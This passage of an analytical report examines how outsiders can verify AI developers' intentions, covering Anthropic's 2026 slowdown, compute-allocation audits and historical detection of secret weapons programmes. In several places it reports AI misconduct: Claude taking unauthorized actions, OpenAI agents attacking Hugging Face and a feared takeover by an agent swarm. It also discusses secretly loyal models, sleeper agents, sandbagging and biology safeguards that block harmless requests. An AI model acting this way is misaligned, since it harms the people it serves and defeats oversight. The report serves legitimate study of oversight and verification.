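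| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some of the cost later | Developing a model whose reasoning is easier to inspect |

One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first Claude model until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. They treated the delay as a sign of restraint because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. The company's behaviour in 2026 is harder to interpret.

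### Anthropic's call to slow down

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work before it asked others to do so. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and couldn't return until they met certain security goals. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdown was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

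In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and he worried that a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

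His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Meanwhile, its progress was speeding up, and METR later estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

People interpreted this combination very differently. Amodei may have been sincere and thought that slowing down alone would achieve little, or the essay may have been good marketing for a company about to sell shares. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reported that China's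 Global Times saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, while other readers thought that pacing was nowhere near enough.

Both explanations could be true, since a leader can sincerely want a slowdown and also benefit from one. The essay is weak evidence either way. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support for the plan. If leaders with different records and motives all say much the same thing, we can't learn much about any of them from those statements.

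The commitment to embedded evaluators was more informative, since evaluators might catch a company lying, but its value depends on whether the company honors it. OpenAI made a similar commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

Anthropic took more expensive steps in the autumn and described them on 30 November. It had postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety work and was moving more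 than 100 others.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 11. But the delay affects only one stage of training, and the company could still improve its existing models in other ways. Outsiders also can't tell whether the next model would have been ready to train in November, although embedded evaluators might be able to.

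*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to mind the delay. If announcing a delay makes a company more valuable, an insincere company would want to announce one too, and the signal fails the separating condition. However, one morning's share price is a poor measure of the delay's cost. Nolan also describes unconfirmed rumours from the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have affected the price. The shares had already been volatile. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that they had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

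Amodei recommended that companies wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. As one of its new measures, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, though he said it might grow. A sincere company might do this if it feared that rivals would overtake it during a longer wait. That fear was plausible, because the day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's leap. But a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little might make the same choice.

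Amodei has argued that Anthropic sends costly signals. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a public exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals, its heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and a new version of its safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied that the deals and research spending were ordinary business from before his call for a slowdown, and that the policy change was necessary for flexibility. He admitted some mistakes on other points.

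He also listed sacrifices Anthropic has made. It had models like Mythos in February but did not make them generally available until June, and he thinks the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months. Its biology safeguards block so many harmless requests that competitors advertise their more permissive models. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each decision. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. A company might, for example, hold back a model to avoid blame for an attack. Still, the delay of Mythos is better evidence than the September essay, because Anthropic had a finished product and gave up sales. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic will sacrifice something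 for safety. But the change to its safety policy loosened a commitment that had constrained it, which makes it much harder to predict what Anthropic would do if safety meant losing the lead.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

In October, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

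The simplest explanation is that Moonshot wanted to make its model less useful to criminals. But it also had reasons to look responsible, since it wants foreign customers and depends on chips that the United States can restrict. Or it may have weakened the public model while keeping the stronger one for itself or its government. There is no public evidence that it did, but the 90.5% score Moonshot reported presumably came from testing a version with the stronger skills, and a copy could still exist.

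This action does little to distinguish between these explanations. Scoring 9.5 points lower on one hacking test will probably lose Moonshot few customers, and a company that secretly kept the stronger version would lose no more than an honest one. Moonshot's decision is therefore only weak evidence of its intent, even if it prevents some attacks. It would be more convincing if Moonshot let outsiders inspect its training data and confirm that it had kept no stronger copy, though a hidden copy is very easy to store.

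The hacking score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, about five-sixths of the 57.5 points it would have risen without the removal. Moonshot may have missed some of the relevant material, but most of the improvement probably came from better general abilities, such as coding. If so, a high hacking score is poor evidence that a developer was trying to build a hacking model.

Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so outsiders can check the score themselves and fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities. Attackers can also fine-tune it, and might restore some of what Moonshot removed. The release is evidence of openness but not necessarily of caution, because a company determined to prevent misuse might have kept the weights private, and one that wanted to hide the model's abilities would have had even more reason to do so.

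### A model with a hidden loyalty

A developer could also declare a model and submit it for testing but conceal whom it serves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls this a secret loyalty. Such a model would appear to follow the law and its official instructions while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group, perhaps by helping them seize power.

Government officials or foreign adversaries might try to create such a model, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A chief executive whose staff consisted mostly of obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, without telling any other human. Those models could then pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually control military equipment. This would require much more capable AI than existed in 2025, when Forethought published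 its report, although researchers had already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

If auditors found that a model gave unusual weight to the chief executive's requests, this might be the first sign of a planned coup, but it could also be an accident of training or a rule adopted for convenience. Forethought gives the example of a military system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The system might then obey an illegal order even though nobody was planning a coup when they trained it.

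A clean audit would be ambiguous too. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the developer is technologically far ahead of its overseers. It recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. Agreeing to this could be credible evidence of honest intent, because a disloyal developer would risk exposure while an honest one would risk only its trade secrets.

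Suppose a disloyal chief executive would lose 100 units if exposed and gain 30 from being trusted. If an audit has a 10% chance of finding the loyalty, the expected loss is 10 units, so the executive would agree to it. At 50%, the expected loss is 50 and the executive would refuse. Agreeing to an audit is therefore good evidence of honest intent only if the audit is good at finding hidden loyalties. In the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, investigators caught only one of two deceptive models in each phase. Someone who hoped to gain control of a country might agree even to a good audit, because being trusted would be worth much more to them.

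Auditors may also miss the intent because it doesn't exist yet when they visit. Forethought suggests that leaders might not consider seizing power until a clear opportunity appears. It therefore puts a lot of emphasis on removing the opportunity. It recommends measures that would help whatever the leaders intended: security that even senior executives can't override, shared access to the most capable models, and several independent suppliers for military AI.

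### Following the compute

Spending can be harder to fake than a promise. If a company says safety is its priority, outsiders can ask how much of its compute goes to safety research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which could make it useful for enforcing a slowdown.

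Five days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic published three measurements of its own work. The first showed that Claude leads 26% of its AI research. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Claude did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90% of Anthropic's research, including the 26%, but did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured.

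The second measurement covered the oversight of AI agents. Infobae reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss misbehavior, so it is weak evidence of how careful the company is.

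The third measurement was how Anthropic allocates its compute. In the week of 13–20 July, safety work took up 6% of the compute that the company used for AI research and development. For research done with AI agents, the share was 12%.

The 6% figure may understate how much Anthropic prioritizes safety because, as Anthropic points out, safety research may need less compute than training frontier models does. For example, suppose that 30% of a company's researchers work on safety and the rest on capabilities, and that each safety researcher uses a seventh as much compute as a capabilities researcher. Safety would then account for 30 ÷ (30 + 70 × 7), or about 6% of the compute.

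A change in the safety share would be more informative. The July figure predates Amodei's call and the transfer of staff to safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on slowing down. If the share stayed at 6% after these announcements, outsiders would have reason to ask why. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such measurements, which should make it harder for the company to choose a flattering week.

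### Auditing how a company uses its compute

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more systematic version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. During a slowdown, companies would move compute from improving their models to other uses, such as serving customers, and auditors would check that they did. The AI Futures Project considers a similar requirement in *How to pace the US frontier*. It thinks a well-implemented rule based on each company's level of risk would be ideal, but worries that judgements of risk are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

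Dean and Larsen's method has four steps:

1. **Log.** The company records all its computing work in a database. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the work. Research entries also include the code and data, and inference entries show whether the output feeds back into training. If an AI agent launched a job, the log identifies the agent.
2. **Classify.** The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and people then sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.
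3. **Disclose.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, in which projects that use more compute are more likely to appear.
4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, 66% of the compute goes to capabilities, including 2% for customer conversations that the company later uses in training. At a company that has slowed down, capabilities take 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

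Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where a false statement has consequences. A company could start with the safety framework that California requires and later move the figures to its financial disclosures. Executives might still lie, or staff might mislead them, but Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive who faced real liability would want to check the numbers carefully.

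They don't think the basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is their own estimate for a scheme that nobody has tried at a frontier company. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%. That is nearly a third more than it declared, but still far below 66%, so the audit could detect a company that had ignored the slowdown altogether. The audit would be less useful for checking small categories. In the example without a slowdown, non-capabilities research uses only 4% of the compute, which is less than the possible error.

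Dean and Larsen's biggest worries include compute missing from the company's records and work put in the wrong category. Network taps and other technical checks could help with missing compute at known data centres, but they can't help much with categories, because auditors may know exactly what a chip computed and still disagree about how to classify it.

If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category belonged under capabilities, a random sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misclassified project. But to establish the error, a reader would also have to recognise it from the project's description, and the company would have to lack a plausible defence.

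Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the term is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. For instance, a team studying how a model reasons in order to detect deception might discover a cheaper way to train models. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways, but it is also better at research.

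Anthropic's safety figure covers alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Dean and Larsen might class some of that work as capabilities, so the same research could look more or less responsible depending on who classified it. They argue that the exact definition matters less if companies can't use work classed as non-capabilities to improve their models much. To check that, auditors would have to track how the results were used as well as what the researchers intended.

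## Were hidden weapons programmes detected in time?

Nobody has a list of hidden AI projects to test these methods on. But governments have spent decades looking for secret weapons programmes, and inspectors, commissions and historians have since established much of what those programmes contained. These later findings show how long outsiders took to be sure, and how easily they misjudged intent.

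### A secret programme beside inspected reactors

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the areas they checked made up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

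Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraq was learning to enrich uranium, that is, to raise its share of the isotope that a bomb needs. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that Iraqi officials described the decision to pursue enrichment as a response to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A timeline by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 war, says the enrichment office was set up in early 1982. By 1991 the programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

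The IAEA missed all this partly because its job was to check what Iraq declared. It could have called a special inspection, but it had never used that power, and Davis and Kay found no record of any government asking for one in Iraq. Intelligence services also underestimated the programme. The press had speculated about secret work for years, but in November 1990 US agencies still thought Iraq probably wouldn't have a bomb until the late 1990s, according to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). Experts had overlooked one of Iraq's main enrichment methods because the United States had abandoned it decades earlier as inefficient.

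Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In May 1991 the first team visited a bombed site at Tarmiya, which Iraq said had been a transformer factory, and noticed that it had needed far more electricity than such a factory would use. While the team was in Iraq, an engineer fled the country and described a huge enrichment project. On 28 June a second team turned up unannounced at a military compound. Guards refused to let it in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving at the back. Their colleagues chased the convoy and photographed the equipment, and Iraqi security men fired on them.

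Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July. It admitted to weapons research only in October, after inspectors had seized a progress report on bomb design. Davis and Kay estimate that the programme had been 18–30 months from producing enough material for a bomb. Outsiders discovered it in time largely because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

### Suspicions that took years to confirm

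The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It was then starting a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Outsiders got a strong hint in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. The Spectator (1993) reports that the CIA blamed weapons research and the Kremlin denied it.

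The suspicion remained unproven for ten years. In late October 1989, the director of a major Soviet research institute defected to Britain and described the programme. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that in March 1990 the British and US governments asked Moscow to end it. Russia's president later admitted the cause of the outbreak.

Soviet leaders had misjudged intent too. A history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, summarised in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), concludes that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. The United States had officially halted its programme in 1969, but its intelligence operatives may have encouraged the mistake by spreading false stories about secret American weapons.

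In Iran's case, the first public sign came in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building an underground enrichment plant at Natanz. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran, 2002-05* notes a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence had supplied the evidence. The head of the IAEA visited in February 2003, and Iran declared two plants there, one designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium).

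The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) adds that Iran had failed to report uranium it imported in 1991, and acknowledged the import only after the supplier confirmed the sale. Iran first said its enrichment programme began in 1997 but later, according to the Arms Control Association, corrected the date to 1985. The Mail & Guardian's *Tehran accused of 18-year cover-up* (November 2003) reported that the IAEA had found systematic concealment.

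Iran said it wanted fuel for power stations. Its enrichment plants could not show whether this was true, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material. US intelligence officials later said that Iran had also run a secret project to design a warhead, and had halted it while continuing to enrich uranium and develop missiles. Iran had therefore stopped the work that gave the clearest evidence of intent while continuing work that was dual use.

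The same officials described Syria's hidden reactor in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They had evidence from 2001 of dealings between Syria and North Korean nuclear organisations, and by 2003 they judged the dealings were probably nuclear. In 2005 they learned roughly where the work was happening. Satellite pictures then showed a large building in the desert, but it had none of the outward signs of a reactor, such as a visible cooling system. A US diplomatic cable published by Scoop (2008) describes it as still an "enigmatic site" in autumn 2006.

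In spring 2007, dozens of photographs taken inside and around the building confirmed that it housed a reactor. Analysts checked the photographs by matching windows, doors and holes in the walls with satellite pictures. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, about a month after Syria had finished the last outwardly visible work needed before start-up.

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel and no work on a warhead. They still told the president that they believed it was for weapons, since it could not supply electricity, was poorly suited to research, and had cost Syria a lot of money and exposed it to political risk. Their low confidence reflected the lack of direct evidence, but someone who heard only that phrase might have thought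 they doubted their conclusion. The conclusion alone would not have shown how much they relied on ruling out other uses.

### A mistaken judgement about Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was making chemical and biological weapons again and had restarted its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission found that they had been wrong on all three.

The main evidence of a nuclear programme was the strong aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy in 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets, and the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The agencies that favoured centrifuges focused on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. A better question was how much more likely Iraq was to seek such tubes if it was enriching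 uranium than if it was making rockets.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was no evidence of a nuclear programme. The commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove, and had in effect required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

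The biological evidence came almost entirely from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. The president's daily briefings made the problem worse because several reports from the same source could look like independent confirmation.

The commission traced part of the mistake to 1991. Analysts had badly underestimated Iraq once and were afraid of doing so again. The commission thought their initial suspicion was reasonable, given Iraq's record of deception, but found that it had hardened into a presumption. Better spying might not have corrected the mistake, because only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop the work and destroy the weapons.

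International inspectors came much closer to the truth. In January 2003 the IAEA reported that no important nuclear disarmament questions had remained open when inspections stopped in December 1998, according to the text at the Acronym Institute. Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the agency's head told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and asked for more time. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) credits the agency's thorough methods and its independence from any single government. Baute ran the agency's Iraq office and had an interest in defending it, but the search after the war supported the inspectors' findings.

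### How long detection took

Detection lag is the time from when an activity starts to when outsiders recognise it. The first table gives the dates for each case, and the second gives the lags.

| Case | Start | First sign | Moment of confidence | What settled it | What outsiders believed about intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Early 1982 | Late 1980s, in the press | July 1991 | A defector and surprise inspections | They suspected a bomb, and documents confirmed it that autumn |
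| Soviet biological weapons | 1972 | 1979 | October 1989 | A defector | Weapons, correctly |
| Iran's enrichment | 1985 | August 2002 | February 2003 | A tip, then an IAEA visit | Disputed between fuel and weapons |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2001 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside | Weapons, with little direct evidence |
| Iraq in 2003 | No active programme | 2001, the tubes | October 2002, mistakenly | Searches after the war | Rearmament, mistakenly |

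| Case | Start to first sign | First sign to confidence | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | 5–7 years | 2–4 years | About 9½ years |
| Soviet biological weapons | 7 years | 10 years | About 17 years |
| Iran's enrichment | 17 years | 6 months | About 17½ years |
| Syria's reactor | Less than a year | 6 years | About 6 years |

The four real programmes had an average lag of about 12½ years, but the figures depend on what counts as the start. Syria's dealings with North Korea probably began in 1997, which would make its lag ten years. Construction at Natanz began only about three years before Iran declared the site.

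Programmes that nobody ever discovered are missing from the tables, so the average may be far too low. Suppose eight states ran secret programmes, and outsiders found four after an average of 12½ years while the other four were still hidden after 30. The average time undetected would be 12½ years for the known cases but more than 21 for all eight. There may be a smaller bias in the other direction, because a project that spies exposed within months is less likely to become a famous case.

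Inside information was important in all four real cases, but Curveball also claimed to have it. The successful investigators could check what they heard or saw. Inspectors in Iraq photographed the equipment that fitted the defector's story, and analysts compared the pictures from Syria with the building. Nobody had adequately checked Curveball's account.

### Evidence from silence

In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb in secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet work resume. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that intelligence confirmed the Western project and that Flerov returned from the front in 1943 to join the Soviet effort.

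Flerov could infer something from the silence because physicists had recently been publishing freely. If they had never published much, the missing papers would have been poor evidence. In 2002, the CIA suggested that it had so little information about Iraq's programmes partly because Iraq was good at hiding them. This argument from silence was weaker, because a country with no programmes would also have produced little information.

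If several AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, that could be a useful clue. But the leading companies already keep much of their best research secret, so an observer today would see a smaller change than Flerov did.

### From declared material to undeclared activity

The failure in Iraq changed what inspectors looked for. Baute writes that governments had wrongly assumed NPT members would keep their promises, which left the IAEA to check only declared materials and installations. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared activity too. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* attributes this change to events in South Africa and North Korea as well as Iraq. Baute thinks inspectors with such powers would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared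 buildings at Tuwaitha.

Inspectors also began to use evidence from outside the declarations. Before 1991, the IAEA's policy was not to work with intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used their tips and aerial pictures to choose sites, and it swabbed surfaces for particles that could reveal past nuclear work.

These powers apply only to states that accept them. In 2003 Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran, saying that only an Additional Protocol would require it to. Its older agreement didn't require it to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The smaller plant at Natanz was due to start in June 2003, so under that rule Iran could have waited until about the end of 2002 to report it, months after the opposition group's announcement. In 1992 the IAEA's board had asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to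 build it, but Iran didn't agree to do so until February 2003.

Even nearly unlimited access may not produce quick answers. The Security Council expected the work in Iraq to take months at most, but inspectors needed until early 1994 to finish removing or destroying the forbidden materials and equipment. Iraq handed over many of its documents on centrifuges and weapons design only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the programmes, left the country and Iraq expected him to reveal what he knew.

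The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the Additional Protocol in one respect. Any member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. One plausible reason is that a government whose accusation turns up nothing will be embarrassed and may face a challenge in return. The IAEA had the power to make special inspections in Iraq but did not use it, which suggests that an AI agreement would also need to settle who must act on a suspicion. Routine inspections at short notice would help because they would not require an accusation.

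### Three inspections or seven

Governments that want the same treaty may still disagree about how many inspections are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

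Suppose, for illustration, that one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 6% chance of including the test and seven would have a 14% chance. Good intelligence would improve both figures, but neither number of visits could guarantee detection. The governments had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and how much opportunity for spying to give the other side to reduce it. They also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

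An August 2026 article in the security publication War on the Rocks applies this history to AI. It considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. It mainly argues that each extra measure that reassures one side may expose more of the other side's secrets. Records of how chips are connected and used could show that a training run was below the agreed limit, but they could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and which sites did military work.

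This problem is worse for some weapons than others. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and inspecting it may reveal valuable commercial secrets. The article places AI data centres between the two, because they are large and visible but mix permitted and forbidden work.

Better technology may not remove the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. An AI system that can find a forbidden training run in power and chip records may also be able to infer a company's research schedule from them. A state must also consider what a rival could learn from the same records years later, with better AI. If the state shares less for this reason, the remaining uncertainty gives domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more inspections.

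The article proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The proposed sealed computing facilities, which would reveal only whether a sample passed, are meant to do this. They would leak less information, though even a series of pass-or-fail results might reveal when a laboratory was busy. War on the Rocks calls it a conjecture that such a system could work against a hostile state.

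The bargain also depends on both sides preferring warning to surprise. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, and no inspection technique can change that.

### How AI compares with these programmes

AI projects would probably leave fewer physical traces than most of these programmes. Iraq needed 27,000 people, but a hidden AI project might need far fewer as models take over research. Even large physical traces did not always reveal a site's purpose. The enrichment plant at Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, about as much power as the computers at Huawei's Horinger site use, but during the Gulf War analysts thought the plant might be a missile factory.

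AI also develops faster than these weapons programmes did. Syria's reactor had the shortest detection lag of the four real programmes, at about six years. Companies now build the largest AI data centres in under two years. If the compute used for frontier training kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years. A search that took six years would find a project that had long since switched to other chips and models.

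AI depends on a few chipmakers whose sales governments could track, whereas Davis and Kay report that the parts for Iraq's main enrichment method were uncontrolled goods that any research laboratory could buy.

But tracking sales has limits. From May 2002 the IAEA reviewed every contract for exports to Iraq, which helped it understand Iraq's purchasing networks and identify the goods that would be hardest to obtain for a nuclear programme. Baute writes that even this information, combined with evidence of secret purchases, was far from enough to establish what was happening inside the country, so inspectors had to return to find out.

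## Does warning of dangerous AI development come early enough to act?

Slow detection isn't always too late. Outsiders took about six years to recognise Syria's reactor, and Israeli aircraft still destroyed it before it started up. A search that took only a year would fail if the AI project it was looking for needed just ten months. Warning is therefore timely if:

detection lag + time to confirm + time to decide + time to respond < time from the project's start to the dangerous capability

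Nuclear inspectors plan around how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1–3 months for the same material in used reactor fuel, and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state already has the plants it needs and has tested its methods.

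In an older edition of the glossary, the IAEA set its standard detection goals at one month, three months and one year for roughly the same categories. Even with these goals, a state that diverted metal could finish the weapon parts well within the month.

There is no agreed table like this for AI, but the same reasoning applies. A company with the chips and a strong model is like a state holding plutonium metal, while a group still collecting chips is more like a state with low-enriched uranium.

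### The left-hand side

Detection lag is the term with the most evidence, but nearly all of it comes from weapons programmes, where the lag in known cases ranged from about 6 to 17½ years. Confirmation can be much faster. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's help, and the IAEA visited Natanz in Iran six months after the public tip about the site.

It is much harder to say how long a decision would take, because no government has publicly had to make one about a hidden AI project. The nearest case is a company's decision about itself. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned that by then it would have made its models harder to steal and would be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. When it told investors that it had crossed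 the threshold, it added only that it was evaluating the implications.

The response could take the longest. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave open what should follow. If the response is an international agreement, inspectors will need equipment that doesn't exist yet, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that getting it ready would take 1–2 years. Military preparations may take longer. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 in that scenario, navies would face technology they had not expected until far beyond their current planning and purchasing cycles.

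### Thirteen months at Anthropic

Anthropic's acceleration provides one measured lag for AI. METR dates the change to October 2025, but outsiders learned of it in stages:

| Date | Months since October 2025 | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, the first strong public hint |
| July 2026 | 9 | Kwa infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, but some METR colleagues disagree |
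| August 2026 | 10 | Anthropic reports a speed-up of less than a factor of 2 |
| November 2026 | 13 | METR publishes its estimate of about 2 |

The lag was therefore about 6 months for the hint and 13 months for the estimate. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about 25 months' worth of progress in those 13 months.

The evidence in between was mixed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) described the trouble researchers had with their best-known chart just before Mythos Preview appeared. In May, METR faulted Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the effects of partial automation. But in August, according to the Institute for Progress, Epoch AI's independent tests still showed no recent speed-up.

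Nobody could have recognised the change when it happened in October 2025, because a change in a trend only becomes visible after several more models. An evaluator already inside the company might have shortened the 13-month delay by several months, but not eliminated it.

The starting date is also debatable. 80,000 Hours reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Much of the change would then date from around February 2026, when Anthropic first had models like Mythos, and the lag to METR's estimate would be closer to nine months.

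Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which were just the part that Anthropic left unredacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data on other companies' models, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced instead.

This lag may not be typical. Anthropic opened its records to METR, so the lag could be longer for a company that hid its acceleration. It could also be shorter, because no government was searching urgently in this case, and an investigation with legal powers might have started in April instead of August.

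### What changes during a delay

The cost of a delay depends on how fast AI improves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that the length of task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth during a delay is then:

growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

Task length would grow roughly tenfold (2^3.33) in twelve months and about 1.5-fold in two. During METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, it would have grown about 1.6-fold.

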